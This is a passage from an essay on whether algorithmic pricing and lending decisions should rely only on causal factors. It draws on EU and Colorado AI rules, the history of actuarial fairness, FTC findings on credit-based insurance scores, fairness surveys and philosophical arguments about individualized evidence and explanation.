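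Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have been able to fine violations since 2 August 2025. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to delay the Act's implementation, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Commission had originally proposed moving the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on benefits, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it did not propose postponing the two bans. When the high-risk duties do apply, they will require only that the data used to train and test a system be relevant to its purpose, without defining relevance as causal.

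European credit law is more specific about what information lenders may use. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess applicants using relevant information on their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and bars them from taking information from social networks. An applicant's email provider is not really a financial circumstance, so the directive seems to rule out the furniture shop's method for the loans it covers. However, it exempts some short, interest-free deferrals of payment, which might include the shop's own invoices.

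### What became of Colorado's general AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI. It would have required businesses to take steps against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before it was due to start. On 14 May the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law.

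Colorado's new law does not limit which facts a system may use. When a system contributes to a bad outcome for someone, that person can have incorrect data about them corrected, but they cannot demand changes to a prediction or score. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider "relevant" evidence and not simply defer to the system, so a rental applicant could argue that their email address has nothing to do with paying rent, though the reviewer could disagree. Insurers subject to the state's 2021 insurance law automatically count as complying with the new law.

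State officials are still writing the detailed rules. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require businesses to give the principal reasons for a bad outcome. Naming the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. If the system drew an inference, the business would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. In the department's example, an employer that inferred a job applicant's socioeconomic status from their location and work history would have to say so.

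The draft thus goes beyond the federal credit rule. A lender that estimated income from an email address would have to disclose the estimate as well as the address, and the applicant could reply that the estimate was wrong. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that, under the August draft, an employer could not use a product whose vendor could not supply the principal reasons for each result. The draft would not stop a business from using a correlate that it had disclosed.

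The department published a revised draft on 6 October and kept the January start date. It promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but this did not satisfy the US Chamber of Commerce, which wanted at least 12 more months before the duties applied. Crenshaw (2026) sets out the Chamber's objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

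### From correlation to something near a cause

The table ranks the rules by how much a decision-maker must show about an input beyond the fact that it predicts the target. The middle of the order is debatable because the New York and European standards of relevance do not fit neatly on a scale from correlation to cause.

| Rule | What must connect the input with the target? | Is correlation enough? | Status |
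|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 law | Nothing | Not even a correlation is necessary | Starts in January 2027 |
| US credit scoring (Regulation B) | A sound statistical relationship, for a system that uses age as a predictor | Yes | In force |
| Hiring tests validated by correlation | A significant correlation with job performance, if the test has unequal effects | Yes | Accepted under the 1978 guidelines |
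| White House Blueprint | Causal research or a reasonable expectation of usefulness | No, but a plausible story is | Never binding |
| EU ban on social scores | A related context and proportionate treatment | Not if the context is unrelated | In force |
| New York's Article 23-A | A bearing on the duties of the job, or an unreasonable risk | Probably not | In force |
| EU ban on predicting crime from profiles | Facts linked to a particular crime | No | In force |
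| Hiring tests validated by content | The test samples the work itself | Correlation is unnecessary | Accepted under the 1978 guidelines |
| Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule | An explanation of why the model predicts performance | No | Proposal |

Of the binding standards, content validation comes closest to a causal test, because the skill that a work sample measures is a cause of good work. But employers can validate by correlation instead, and the makers of predictive hiring tools have good reason to do so. Grimmelmann and Westreich would remove that option only for models with unequal effects across groups, so an employer could still select drivers by their hobbies if the model affected every group equally.

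## Is a price fair because it matches expected cost?

Insurers defend credit records and similar factors on moral as well as legal grounds. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People should pay their own expected cost, because otherwise other customers have to pay it for them.
2. Better prediction brings premiums closer to expected cost.
3. Any factor that improves prediction therefore makes premiums fairer, whether or not it causes losses.

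If this is right, the causal restriction makes insurance less fair every time it removes a useful factor.

Matching price to expected cost is appealing because low-risk drivers don't have to subsidize riskier ones. If our hypothetical car insurer charged everyone the same, the premium would be $1,000, and careful low-mileage drivers, who cost $400 a year, would each pay $600 towards other people's crashes. *Big Data Artificial Intelligence Dispelling Five Common Myths* (Klarkowski, 2025), a paper from the insurers' association NAMIC, lists as a myth the idea that fairness means charging everyone the same price.

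But the basic idea of actuarial fairness is not enough for this argument, since the insurer's price lists with and without credit both satisfy it. The argument for the list with credit also needs the claim that premiums should match expected losses as closely as possible. Landes describes the standard this way in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*

### How expected cost became the fair price

*What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, by Heras, Pradier and Teira, traces actuarial fairness to Aristotle. Aristotle thought that two people with equal claims to something but unequal shares of it should each end up with the average. In 1556 the Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto extended this to business partnerships with uncertain returns, arguing that partners who took unequal risks should divide the proceeds in proportion to those risks. Soto used the same idea to distinguish insurance from usury.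 A lender was owed the money whatever happened, whereas an insurer earned the premium by taking on a risk.

A century later the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens expressed the principle as a calculation. If a game is equally likely to pay *a* or *b*, a place in it is worth (*a* + *b*)/2. When the chances are unequal, each payoff is weighted by its probability. The $400 expected cost of our careful low-mileage driver comes from the same calculation.

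This calculation needs probabilities, but some early writers started from judgments about fairness instead. The French jurist Jean Domat thought an agreement was fair if the parties were equally uncertain about the outcome. For example, several people could fairly pay into a fund for their daughters' dowries if none of them knew who would have a daughter. The Dutch statesman Jan de Witt reasoned similarly in 1671, when working out what the state should charge for life annuities, which pay the buyer an income until death. He imagined a bet between a person of 40 and a person of 58. The younger would get 2,000 florins if the older died within six months, and the older would get 3,000 if the younger did. De Witt thought neither could complain about these terms, so he inferred that the older person was one and a half times as likely to die in that period. A modern actuary would instead estimate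 the probabilities first and use them to set fair terms.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of deaths in the city of Breslau to calculate that the odds against dying within a year were 100 to 1 at age 20 and 38 to 1 at age 50. Such calculations seemed to make it possible to find one correct price for each person, but other researchers then produced tables that disagreed. In the tables that Heras and colleagues compare, life expectancy at age six ranges from 19 to 48 years, and the prices of an annuity at that age differ by 80%. Heras and colleagues conclude that the hope of a single objective price collapsed in the eighteenth century. They suspect that talk of fair prices survived partly as marketing, because it helped insurers attract healthy customers with lower premiums.

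The two approaches conflicted in a dispute over a widows' pension fund that opened in Hanover in 1767 and recruited more than 5,000 couples. In the early 1780s many subscribers refused to pay, complaining that the fund's founders had cheated them by miscalculating. Jurists from Leipzig replied that the contract depended on how long people lived, which was completely uncertain for everyone.

Heras and his co-authors have since defended a version of Domat's view in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (2024). They argue that the fair price is the one the parties agree on when they are equally uncertain about the insured event. This standard doesn't require pricing factors to be causal, but it makes factors kept secret from customers suspect. An insurer that knows how a credit score relates to claims is less uncertain than a customer who doesn't, though it could fix that by telling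 the customer. Customers may also know things the insurer doesn't, such as that they drive carelessly despite having good credit.

### One driver with five fair prices

Eighteenth-century actuaries disagreed because their tables covered different populations. The same problem arises within one company's records. For example, the expected cost of a careful, low-mileage driver whose credit suffered during an illness depends on what the insurer knows.

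| Information the insurer uses | Expected cost of this driver |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| Credit record | $1,240 |
| Mileage | $800 |
| Mileage and credit record | $1,040 |
| Mileage and how carefully the person drives | $400 |

Each figure is the average cost of a group the driver belongs to. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem. Even the $400 figure would change again if the insurer learned that the driver never went out at night. An insurer that could foresee everything would charge $10,000 to the four in a hundred who were going to crash and nothing to the rest, and nobody would have a reason to buy its insurance. So people's "own" expected cost, as the first premise calls it, depends on the insurer's information as well as on the customer.

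A defender could reply that insurers should use the best information available. For the sick driver, that raises the price from $800 to $1,040, although the driver's true cost is $400. The second premise is therefore false for this driver. It may still be true on average, which we can check using the example.

If the insurer uses mileage alone, every low-mileage driver's premium is $400 above or below their true cost. Adding credit reduces this error to $160 for 800 of the 1,000 drivers but raises it to $640 for the other 200. Half of those 200 are careful people with bad credit, who pay too much, and half are careless people with good credit, who pay too little. The average error still falls from $400 to $256.

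Adding a causal factor can also move some drivers' premiums further from their true cost. Suppose an insurer charges everyone $1,000, then adjusts the price for mileage, which is a real cause of crashes. Careful high-mileage drivers cost the insurer $800, but their premium rises to $1,200. Careless low-mileage drivers cost $1,200, but their premium falls to $800. Half of all drivers end up further from their true cost, and the average error stays at $400, though the largest errors, of $600, disappear. Any factor added to an incomplete formula can have this effect. That is a good reason to doubt that more prediction is automatically fairer, but since it applies to causes and correlates alike, it is a poor reason to prefer causes.

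### Risks that are nobody's fault

The first premise is more plausible for some costs than others. Someone who drives 30,000 miles a year for pleasure has little reason to object to paying for the extra crashes. It is less obvious that people should pay more because they have an inherited disease or are 18. Under actuarial fairness, high-risk customers pay more whether their risk comes from recklessness or bad luck, and low-risk customers pay less even if their low risk is also a matter of luck.

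The usual reply is that someone has to bear the cost, and the other customers, some of whom would pay more if the insurer stopped considering credit, aren't to blame for it either. If society wants to help sick people, it could do so through taxes, which can take account of income, rather than through the premiums of other customers at the same insurer. This is a reasonable objection to using car insurance for redistribution, but it shows only that it is unclear who else should pay, not that people with bad luck deserve to pay more.

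Another defence of cost-based prices is that they encourage people to be careful. A driver who goes from high to low mileage saves $400 a year and lowers their chance of crashing by four percentage points, so the saving matches the reduction in claims. A low-mileage driver who repairs a bad credit record saves $480 but is no less likely to crash. The incentive argument therefore supports charging for causes that people can change. It gives insurers no reason to charge for credit, or for age, which is a cause but one people can't change.

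Kenneth Abraham, an American scholar of insurance law, wrote about this conflict between efficiency and fairness in the 1980s. Detailed risk classification can be efficient when it gives people a reason to reduce their risk. It can also burden people for things outside their control, and it leaves less risk for the group to share.

### How much risk should insurance share?

People can share risk fully even when each pays exactly their expected cost. Among 100 careful low-mileage drivers, for example, about four crash each year, at $10,000 per crash. Each of the 100 pays $400 so that none of them has to pay $10,000. Critics often object that insurance exists to share risk, so prices that separate good risks from bad ones defeat its purpose. But actuarially fair prices end only the sharing between groups whose expected costs differ, and critics have to explain why insurance should include that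 as well.

One good explanation is that people might want protection against becoming a bad risk. At 25, few drivers know whether illness or divorce will ruin their credit by 40. They might all prefer a premium of $800 to paying $560 if their credit stays good and $1,040 if it doesn't. But once they know which price they would pay, those with good credit have a reason to back out.

Crooked Timber's *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?* discusses a book by Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm, who worry about how better data will affect the welfare state. Data on health, lifestyle and perhaps genes could make people's risks far more predictable, which may change what they buy and how they vote on social insurance. This would happen whether the data recorded causes or correlates. Genes can cause disease, so restricting insurers to causal factors would not stop them from separating people by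 their genes.

### What happens when one insurer gives up credit?

An insurer that dislikes credit scoring may be unable to stop using it, because of adverse selection. If our insurer charges its 1,000 low-mileage drivers $800 each, a rival that checks credit can take the 500 with good records by offering them $560. Our insurer then collects $400,000 from the 500 who remain and pays $520,000 in claims, a loss of $240 per driver.

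The insurer could raise its premium to $1,040 and break even. But drivers with good credit would then pay $560 at the rival and drivers with bad credit would pay $1,040 at the insurer, just as if both companies had used credit. The insurer would have lost half its customers without helping the drivers with bad credit, as it had wanted to.

Something similar happened in the US. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, describes how the insurer Progressive moved into the market for lower-risk drivers in the early 1990s. Progressive used better risk prediction to find drivers whom other companies were overcharging for their risk, and offered them the same cover for less. Its success pushed competitors to improve their own predictions, and many began using credit data to do so. By the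 time of the report, the 15 largest car insurers, with 72% of the market, all used credit scores.

A rule that binds every insurer stops this, but drivers can still buy less insurance. A careful low-mileage driver who costs an insurer $400 would have to pay $800 whichever insurer they chose. If 200 of the 500 careful drivers gave up their cover, the remaining 800 drivers would cost an average of $900, so premiums would have to rise by $100. That increase might lead other careful drivers to give up their cover too. If all of them did, the premium would reach $1,200.

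Low-risk people will leave an insurance pool that overcharges them only if they know they are low-risk and are free to leave. The nineteenth-century life insurance societies that ignored age failed under those conditions, since people knew their age and nobody had to join. Car insurance is different because nearly every US state requires drivers to have liability cover, which pays for harm to others. A driver who wants to leave must break the law or stop driving. Drivers can more easily drop optional cover, such as collision cover for damage to their own car. But some may keep even that when it is overpriced, since many people would pay well over the expected loss of $400 to avoid a 4% chance of losing $10,000.

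Using credit can push people out of insurance too. A driver with bad credit who can't afford $1,040 may drive without insurance, and a ban would lower the price to $800. The net effect depends on which group is more sensitive to price. Good estimates are scarce, and the FTC reported little hard data on how much consumers gained from credit scoring. The best evidence is indirect. People still buy car insurance in California, Massachusetts and Hawaii, which effectively banned credit scoring for it before 2007. This suggests that a ban is unlikely to make the market collapse, but it doesn't show how many drivers cut back their cover.

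### Do credit scores predict claims?

Like ordinary credit scores, credit-based insurance scores summarise someone's borrowing history, but they are designed to predict insurance claims. In 2003 Congress ordered a study of their effects. For that study, the FTC collected policy records from five insurers, which together had 27% of the car insurance market in 2000, and sorted the drivers into ten equal groups by score.

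For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on drivers in the lowest-scoring tenth as on those in the highest. The ratio fell to 1.7 when the FTC adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors, because low scorers also looked riskier on those measures. Low scorers cost more mainly because they made more claims, not larger ones. But on comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, fire and similar losses, their claims were also larger, perhaps because their cars were more likely to be stolen.

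Credit looks more useful than this in our hypothetical insurer's records. Among its low-mileage drivers, those with bad credit are 1.9 times as likely to claim as those with good credit, even though the comparison is between the worse and better halves of its customers by credit, not the bottom and top tenths.

The FTC's figures also show that credit scores are a weak guide to what any one driver will claim. Drivers in the lowest-scoring tenth made 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, more than twice the rate in the highest-scoring tenth, but the great majority of these low scorers made no claim. Critics fear that precise pricing will leave each customer in a "risk pool of one", another idea that Klarkowski lists as a myth. Credit scores, at least, are far too imprecise to do that.

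insideARM reported that Pamela Jones Harbour, the only one of the five FTC commissioners to dissent from the study, distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set" and thought the method fell short of the agency's usual standard. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) complained that the report played down the scores' effect on racial minorities, and said other factors might explain the correlation. The FTC had checked its results against a second set of claims records, held by the data company ChoicePoint. Those records generally showed the same pattern for the year of the study, but over the next six months the link between scores and collision claims was much flatter. The correlation seems real, but perhaps less steady than the headline ratio suggests.

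### Why might credit predict claims?

The FTC concluded that there was not enough evidence to say which explanation, if any, was right. Insurers favour the explanation that some people are careful in general, with both money and cars. The main alternative is that people with less money are more likely to claim for the same accident, because they often choose a low deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and can't afford to repair a dent themselves.

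The second explanation, willingness to claim, may account for part of the correlation, but some of the FTC's results suggest that it probably doesn't account for all of it. If low scorers claimed for dents that richer drivers paid for themselves, their average claim should be smaller, yet the FTC found that claim size barely varied with score for most types of cover. Low deductibles could hide the difference, because they increase what the insurer pays on each claim. The gap also appears in claims for damage to other people's property. In these cases the other driver usually wants the money, whatever the policyholder's income, though a rich driver can sometimes settle privately.

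Legislators cared a great deal about which explanation was right. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, Kiviat (2019) studied more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from American debates over credit scoring. Insurers argued that accurate prediction was enough. One actuary told a Florida hearing that even past accidents do not cause future ones, and that every factor would fail if insurers had to prove *why* it worked. But most of the officials who asked for an explanation wanted a plausible account rather than proof, to help them decide whether people with low scores deserved to pay more.

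Many legislators were comfortable with charging irresponsible people more, but not with charging poor people more. The causal restriction does not make this distinction. If carelessness leads to both bad credit and crashes, credit predicts crashes but doesn't cause them, so the restriction would ban its use even though these legislators found this explanation acceptable. If lack of money leads to both bad credit and claims, the restriction would again ban the use of credit, but it would let insurers charge by income instead, because low income would be a cause of claims, and most of these legislators would presumably have thought that worse.

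Legislators also asked what had caused people's low credit scores, which is a separate question from what causes insurance claims. Someone may have missed payments because of an illness or have a thin credit record because they never borrowed. A Michigan legislator thought it absurd that his grandparents should pay more for insurance because they had always paid cash.

### Exceptions for misfortune

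States mostly responded with limits and exceptions. According to the FTC, 48 states had passed laws or rules on the use of credit in insurance by June 2006. Many followed a model law that forbids insurers to refuse cover or raise rates *solely* because of credit. Oregon did not let insurers use credit to raise existing customers' rates, and Maryland banned any use of credit for existing customers. Kiviat reports that by 2019 every state had some limit on credit scoring in car and home insurance, but only four banned it outright.

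A later version of the model law lists "extraordinary life circumstances" in which insurers should make an exception. These include serious illness, divorce, the death of a close relative, identity theft, overseas military deployment and the loss of a job for three months or more. By Kiviat's count, 29 states adopted all or part of the model law.

Such an exception would help the sick driver more than the causal restriction does, and would cost other drivers far less. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 500 low-mileage drivers with bad credit can show that illness caused it, and the insurer treats them as having good credit. Their premiums fall from $1,040 to $560, whereas a ban on using credit would lower them only to $800. The insurer can recover the $9,600 it loses by charging the other 980 drivers about $10 more each. Under a ban, the 500 drivers with good credit would pay an extra $120,000 in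 total, most of which would go to careless drivers.

But exceptions only help people whose misfortune is on the list and who can document it. Someone whose wages were always too low to cover the bills has no event to point to. Exceptions also don't address the complaint that credit has nothing to do with driving, because people who object for that reason want the insurer to ignore credit.

### What do ordinary people consider fair?

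In February 2019, Kiviat (2021, *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*) used a YouGov survey to ask 1,095 American adults how fair it would be for a car insurer to use each of 16 kinds of information to set prices, and for a lender to use each of another 16. Kiviat told them that, according to the insurer's or lender's statistical analysis, every kind helped to predict claims or missed payments. If people accepted the argument for actuarial fairness, they should have rated them all as fair.

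They did not. The table gives some of Kiviat's average ratings, where 1 means very unfair, 3 means neither fair nor unfair, and 5 means very fair.

| Information | Car insurance | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Accident history | 4.07 | Not asked |
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Hard braking and sharp turning | 3.20 | Not asked |
| Credit score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Time of day a person drives | 2.63 | Not asked |
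| Number of recent addresses | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Sex | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Race | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Websites visited | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

Respondents thought using people's grocery purchases or the websites they visit was about as unfair as using their race, even though people choose what they buy and read. They also judged the same fact differently depending on whether a lender or a car insurer used it. For example, 68% thought it fair for a lender to use a credit score, but only 36% thought it fair for a car insurer. In contrast, 75% approved of car insurers using speeding tickets, and 33% approved of lenders using them.

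When Kiviat asked for reasons, people who thought a factor was fair mostly wrote that it was logically related to the outcome. Some reasoned from similar situations, writing for instance that someone who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan. Others reasoned from character, writing that a person who is responsible with credit is likely to be a responsible driver. Far fewer relied on the statistics alone.

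People who thought a factor was unfair sometimes said it was irrelevant, but more often they objected that it grouped together people who deserved different treatment. For example, a person may move house because of an eviction or a promotion. One respondent wrote that someone who drives at night "might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer".

These answers offer some support for requiring that factors be relevant, but not for requiring that they be causes. Accident history got the highest rating for car insurance, though a past accident does little to cause a future one. Time of day got a low rating, though driving in the dark probably causes crashes. Income scored even lower than credit, which suggests that drivers would not welcome a regulator making insurers replace credit with income on causal grounds. Respondents seem to have applied something like the story test, together with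 a judgement about blame.

Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Discrimination and AI in insurance*, a Dutch survey of 999 people. They asked about practices such as charging more for car insurance if the customer's house number contained a letter, as some Dutch insurers had done. Respondents rated nearly all the practices as unfair. Differences in how logical a practice seemed accounted for 84% of the variation in how fair people thought it was. That figure is so high that the two questions may have measured much the same attitude, since people might call a practice illogical because they dislike it. People also rated practices as fairer when they felt customers could influence the premium, but that link was weaker.

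The Dutch respondents were fairly positive about a device that tracks how someone drives. But they thought it unfair for a life insurer to give a discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day, even though exercise plausibly helps people live longer. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that some people may be unable to walk that much, or may exercise in ways a step counter misses.

Neither survey can settle what is fair, and Kiviat's respondents judged each factor without considering who would pay more if insurers stopped using it. Oregon voters had to consider that in 2006, when they voted on whether to ban credit scoring in insurance. Early polls suggested the ban would pass. The industry then spent $5 million arguing that people with good credit should not have to subsidise people with bad credit, and public opinion turned against the ban.

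## Does judging someone by a correlate wrong them?

The argument over actuarial fairness is mostly about how to divide costs among customers. The careful driver whose credit suffered during an illness may have a more personal complaint, that the insurer wronged them by treating bad credit as a sign of bad driving, whatever the effect on other people's premiums. Four arguments could support this complaint, though most come from debates about other topics, such as court evidence and race.

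### Evidence about the person

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagined a lawsuit over a road accident. Mrs Smith is driving home at night when a taxi weaves towards her. She swerves into a parked car and breaks both legs, and she doesn't see what colour the taxi is. The town has two taxi companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab runs six in ten of the taxis out that night. On this evidence, there is a 60% chance that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident. A civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than false, so Mrs Smith should win if she sues Red Cab, but most people are uncomfortable with that result.

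The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. There is a 95% chance that the pellet came from Tice's gun, but it still seems wrong to convict him of murder on that basis.

Thomson suspected that people want evidence causally connected to the fact in dispute, which she called individualized evidence. It can be an effect of that fact. For example, if a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why the witness thought so. It can also be a cause. If Red Cab held a party for its drivers that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, that would help to explain the accident. Or it can share a common cause with the fact. If a red taxi with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks away soon afterwards, the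 drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Such evidence may be less reliable than statistics, since eyewitnesses often make mistakes. Thomson thought it was valuable because a jury relying on it would not be right merely by luck. If Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, we can be 95% sure that he will lose, but we don't know that he will. But if the seller tore up Bertha's only ticket stub before the draw, we can know that she will lose, because the torn stub guarantees it.

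Someone could adapt this into an argument against predictive correlates:

1. It is unjust to burden someone because of a belief about them that would be true only by luck.
2. A belief is true only by luck unless the evidence for it has a suitable causal connection with the fact.
3. A predictive correlate has no such connection with the target.
4. So it is unjust to burden someone because of a predictive correlate.

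Premise 3 is false on Thomson's own definition. A crash next year can't have caused anything in this year's files, so an insurer has no equivalent of the witness who saw a red taxi. But something in the files could still cause the crash or share a cause with it. If carelessness leads to both unpaid bills and crashes, a credit record is connected with future claims in the same way as the drunk driver's second crash is connected with Mrs Smith's accident. The argument therefore supports the connection test, which excludes very little, rather than the any-cause test.

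Premise 1 also fits pricing badly. A jury that holds Red Cab liable declares that Red Cab caused the accident, but an insurer that charges a driver $1,040 doesn't declare that the driver will crash. Nearly nine in ten of its low-mileage drivers with bad credit won't make a claim. If insurers needed a guarantee, they couldn't charge for mileage either.

The argument is stronger when an institution treats someone as having already done something. Suppose a welfare agency finds that 60% of claimants who fit a certain profile have hidden earnings, and it stops the benefits of everyone who fits. An honest claimant is in much the same position as Red Cab. Thomson thought decision-makers need more assurance when a mistake would do more harm, and losing one's income is a serious harm. But Thomson would let the agency look for effects of the hidden earnings, such as payments from an employer, and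 the any-cause test excludes those effects as evidence.

### Respect for a person's choices

The US Supreme Court has often said that governments must treat citizens as individuals, not simply as members of a race. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2020) asked what treating someone as an individual involves. He argued that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they can make their own choices and so partly shape their lives and characters. Judging a person without considering their choices is like judging a work of art while ignoring what the artist did to the raw materials. Eidelson's examples include an employer who rejects an applicant because of a criminal record, despite obvious evidence that the applicant has reformed.

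An argument against correlates could start from this account:

1. Respecting people as individuals means respecting their capacity to shape their own lives.
2. This requires decision-makers to give reasonable weight to evidence of people's choices when it is relevant and reasonably available.
3. A decision-maker who judges someone by a correlate ignores that evidence.
4. So judging someone by a correlate fails to respect them as an individual.

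In his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer questioned the contrast between judging individuals and judging groups. He argued that all judgement relies on generalisation, even when it seems to be about one person. For example, a driving examiner who watches someone for half an hour assumes that people who drive well in a test usually drive well afterwards. A court that believes an eyewitness assumes that people who saw an event in similar conditions are usually right about it. If generalising wrongs people, examiners and courts wrong them too.

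Thomson had already considered a similar objection. She accepted that statistics may ultimately support every causal claim, even the claim that pressing the "T" key made a letter appear on her page. But she thought that statistics about how often a witness gets colours right can support the claim that this taxi looked red because it was red, whereas Red Cab's share of the town's taxis does not support any causal account of the accident.

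Eidelson can accept Schauer's point entirely. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) said that respecting individuals means considering their choices as well as whatever else we know about them, which does not require giving up generalisation. His 2020 article added that respect "never requires excluding true and relevant facts from consideration".

Premise 3 is therefore the weak point. An insurer that uses credit alongside mileage and past accidents is already considering some of a driver's choices. Suppose the sick driver offered data from an in-car device showing years of gentle braking, and the insurer refused to look at it. Eidelson's account gives grounds to object to that refusal, but not to the use of credit. The causal restriction, by contrast, rules out using credit but doesn't require the insurer to consider the braking data.

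Respecting someone may even require considering a fact that a restriction to causally relevant reasons would probably exclude. Eidelson imagines a graduate admissions committee that treats a student's contact with academic mentors as a sign of intellectual drive. Experiments have found that academics reply more readily to white men who seek such contact. The same record may therefore reflect more drive in a Black woman than in a white man, and a committee that ignores race and sex will underestimate her. Race can help the committee interpret the evidence even if it does not cause intellectual drive.

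### Explanations people can act on

In 2009 Washington, D.C., began using a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers. Some lost their jobs and couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain. In *The right to explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to help shape an institution's rules, adapt to them and challenge mistakes.

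Her argument covers only hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that control access to important goods. In outline, it runs:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within such institutions.
2. They need explanations to engage in it.
3. The institutions can provide those explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. So people have a right to them.

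Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation. To influence or challenge a rule, they need to know the reasons for it. To adapt to it, they need to know what generally causes the outcome the institution wants, such as repaying a loan. Correlations don't help people adapt. If a lender tells applicants that T-Online customers repay more often, they still don't know how to become better at repaying.

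A critic of premise 2 might reply that people can challenge a decision without an explanation if they have evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this limited evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh answers that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and wouldn't know what the score was supposed to measure or whether the test measured it well.

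*No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. One version it considers is a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained.

Vredenburgh herself raises a dilemma for premise 3. A short explanation may leave out what matters, a full one may be too complicated to use, and one tailored to each person would be expensive. She proposes general descriptions of the rules, together with experts who would help people for free, as welfare caseworkers do. The Australian government, for instance, used an algorithm to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The algorithm assumed that people earned their yearly income at an even rate, so it sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

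That example is fairly easy because the method can be described in one sentence. For systems too complex to summarise accurately, Vredenburgh would look at what is at stake. She would rule out an opaque system that imposes serious harms or decides who receives something they are entitled to, if people have no chance to learn how to follow its rules. She would be more lenient with systems that distribute other benefits.

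A right to an explanation doesn't imply a right to be judged by causes. Our insurer could tell the sick driver that people who are careless with bills tend to be careless on the road. The driver would then know to dispute the assumption that carelessness caused their bad credit.

The argument does somewhat support the causal restriction if we add that people should benefit from following good advice. Suppose a borrower learns that people with some savings are more likely to repay, because they can cope with an unexpected bill. The borrower saves a month's wages, but the lender refuses them anyway because of their email address. The advice was true but didn't help them get the loan. This gives lenders a good reason to respond to causes that people can change, but no reason to prefer causes they can't change, such as an inherited disease, because knowing about those doesn't help anyone meet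 the lender's standard.

### Why people want the connection to make sense

People may want more from an explanation than advice. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that often share a name. A model is inscrutable if people can't understand its rules even when they can inspect them. It is nonintuitive if they understand the rules but can't see why the relationships behind them should hold. "Yahoo customers default more often" is easy to understand, but it may make no sense to someone who doesn't know about the link to income. They think laws on explanation deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

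They find that people want explanations for three reasons: to have their dignity respected, to learn how to get a different result, and to judge whether the decision had a good basis. People usually make that last judgment by intuition, comparing the stated factor with their own sense of what is relevant.

Selbst and Barocas think intuition can judge factors that are obviously good or obviously bad. But the unexpected patterns that make machine learning useful are often "simply strange" rather than obviously either, and intuition can't settle whether to use them.

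An odd correlation can still be a useful warning. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to need readmission. This looks odd because asthma makes many illnesses more dangerous. The pattern was real, but only because patients with asthma were more likely to go to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that gave them less care because of their low scores could have taken away the treatment that kept those scores low. The oddness was a good reason to investigate, but only an investigation could show what was wrong.

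Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected. A lender could use such records to defend its use of a strange correlate, so the proposal supports careful development rather than a ban on such correlates.

### Does a good prediction justify a decision?

Wang and colleagues object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions based on the prediction. They imagine a state called West Dakota that abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and a statistical assessment of their accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but the model favours applicants from wealthy neighbourhoods, and some families move house to improve their score. Parents can't plan because nobody knows when a child will qualify. Teenagers who pass come to see themselves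 as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can't appeal effectively because they don't know what counted against them.

The general argument is:

1. Institutions that exercise power over people must justify it.
2. Developers justify predictive systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
3. These systems regularly fail to live up to those claims.
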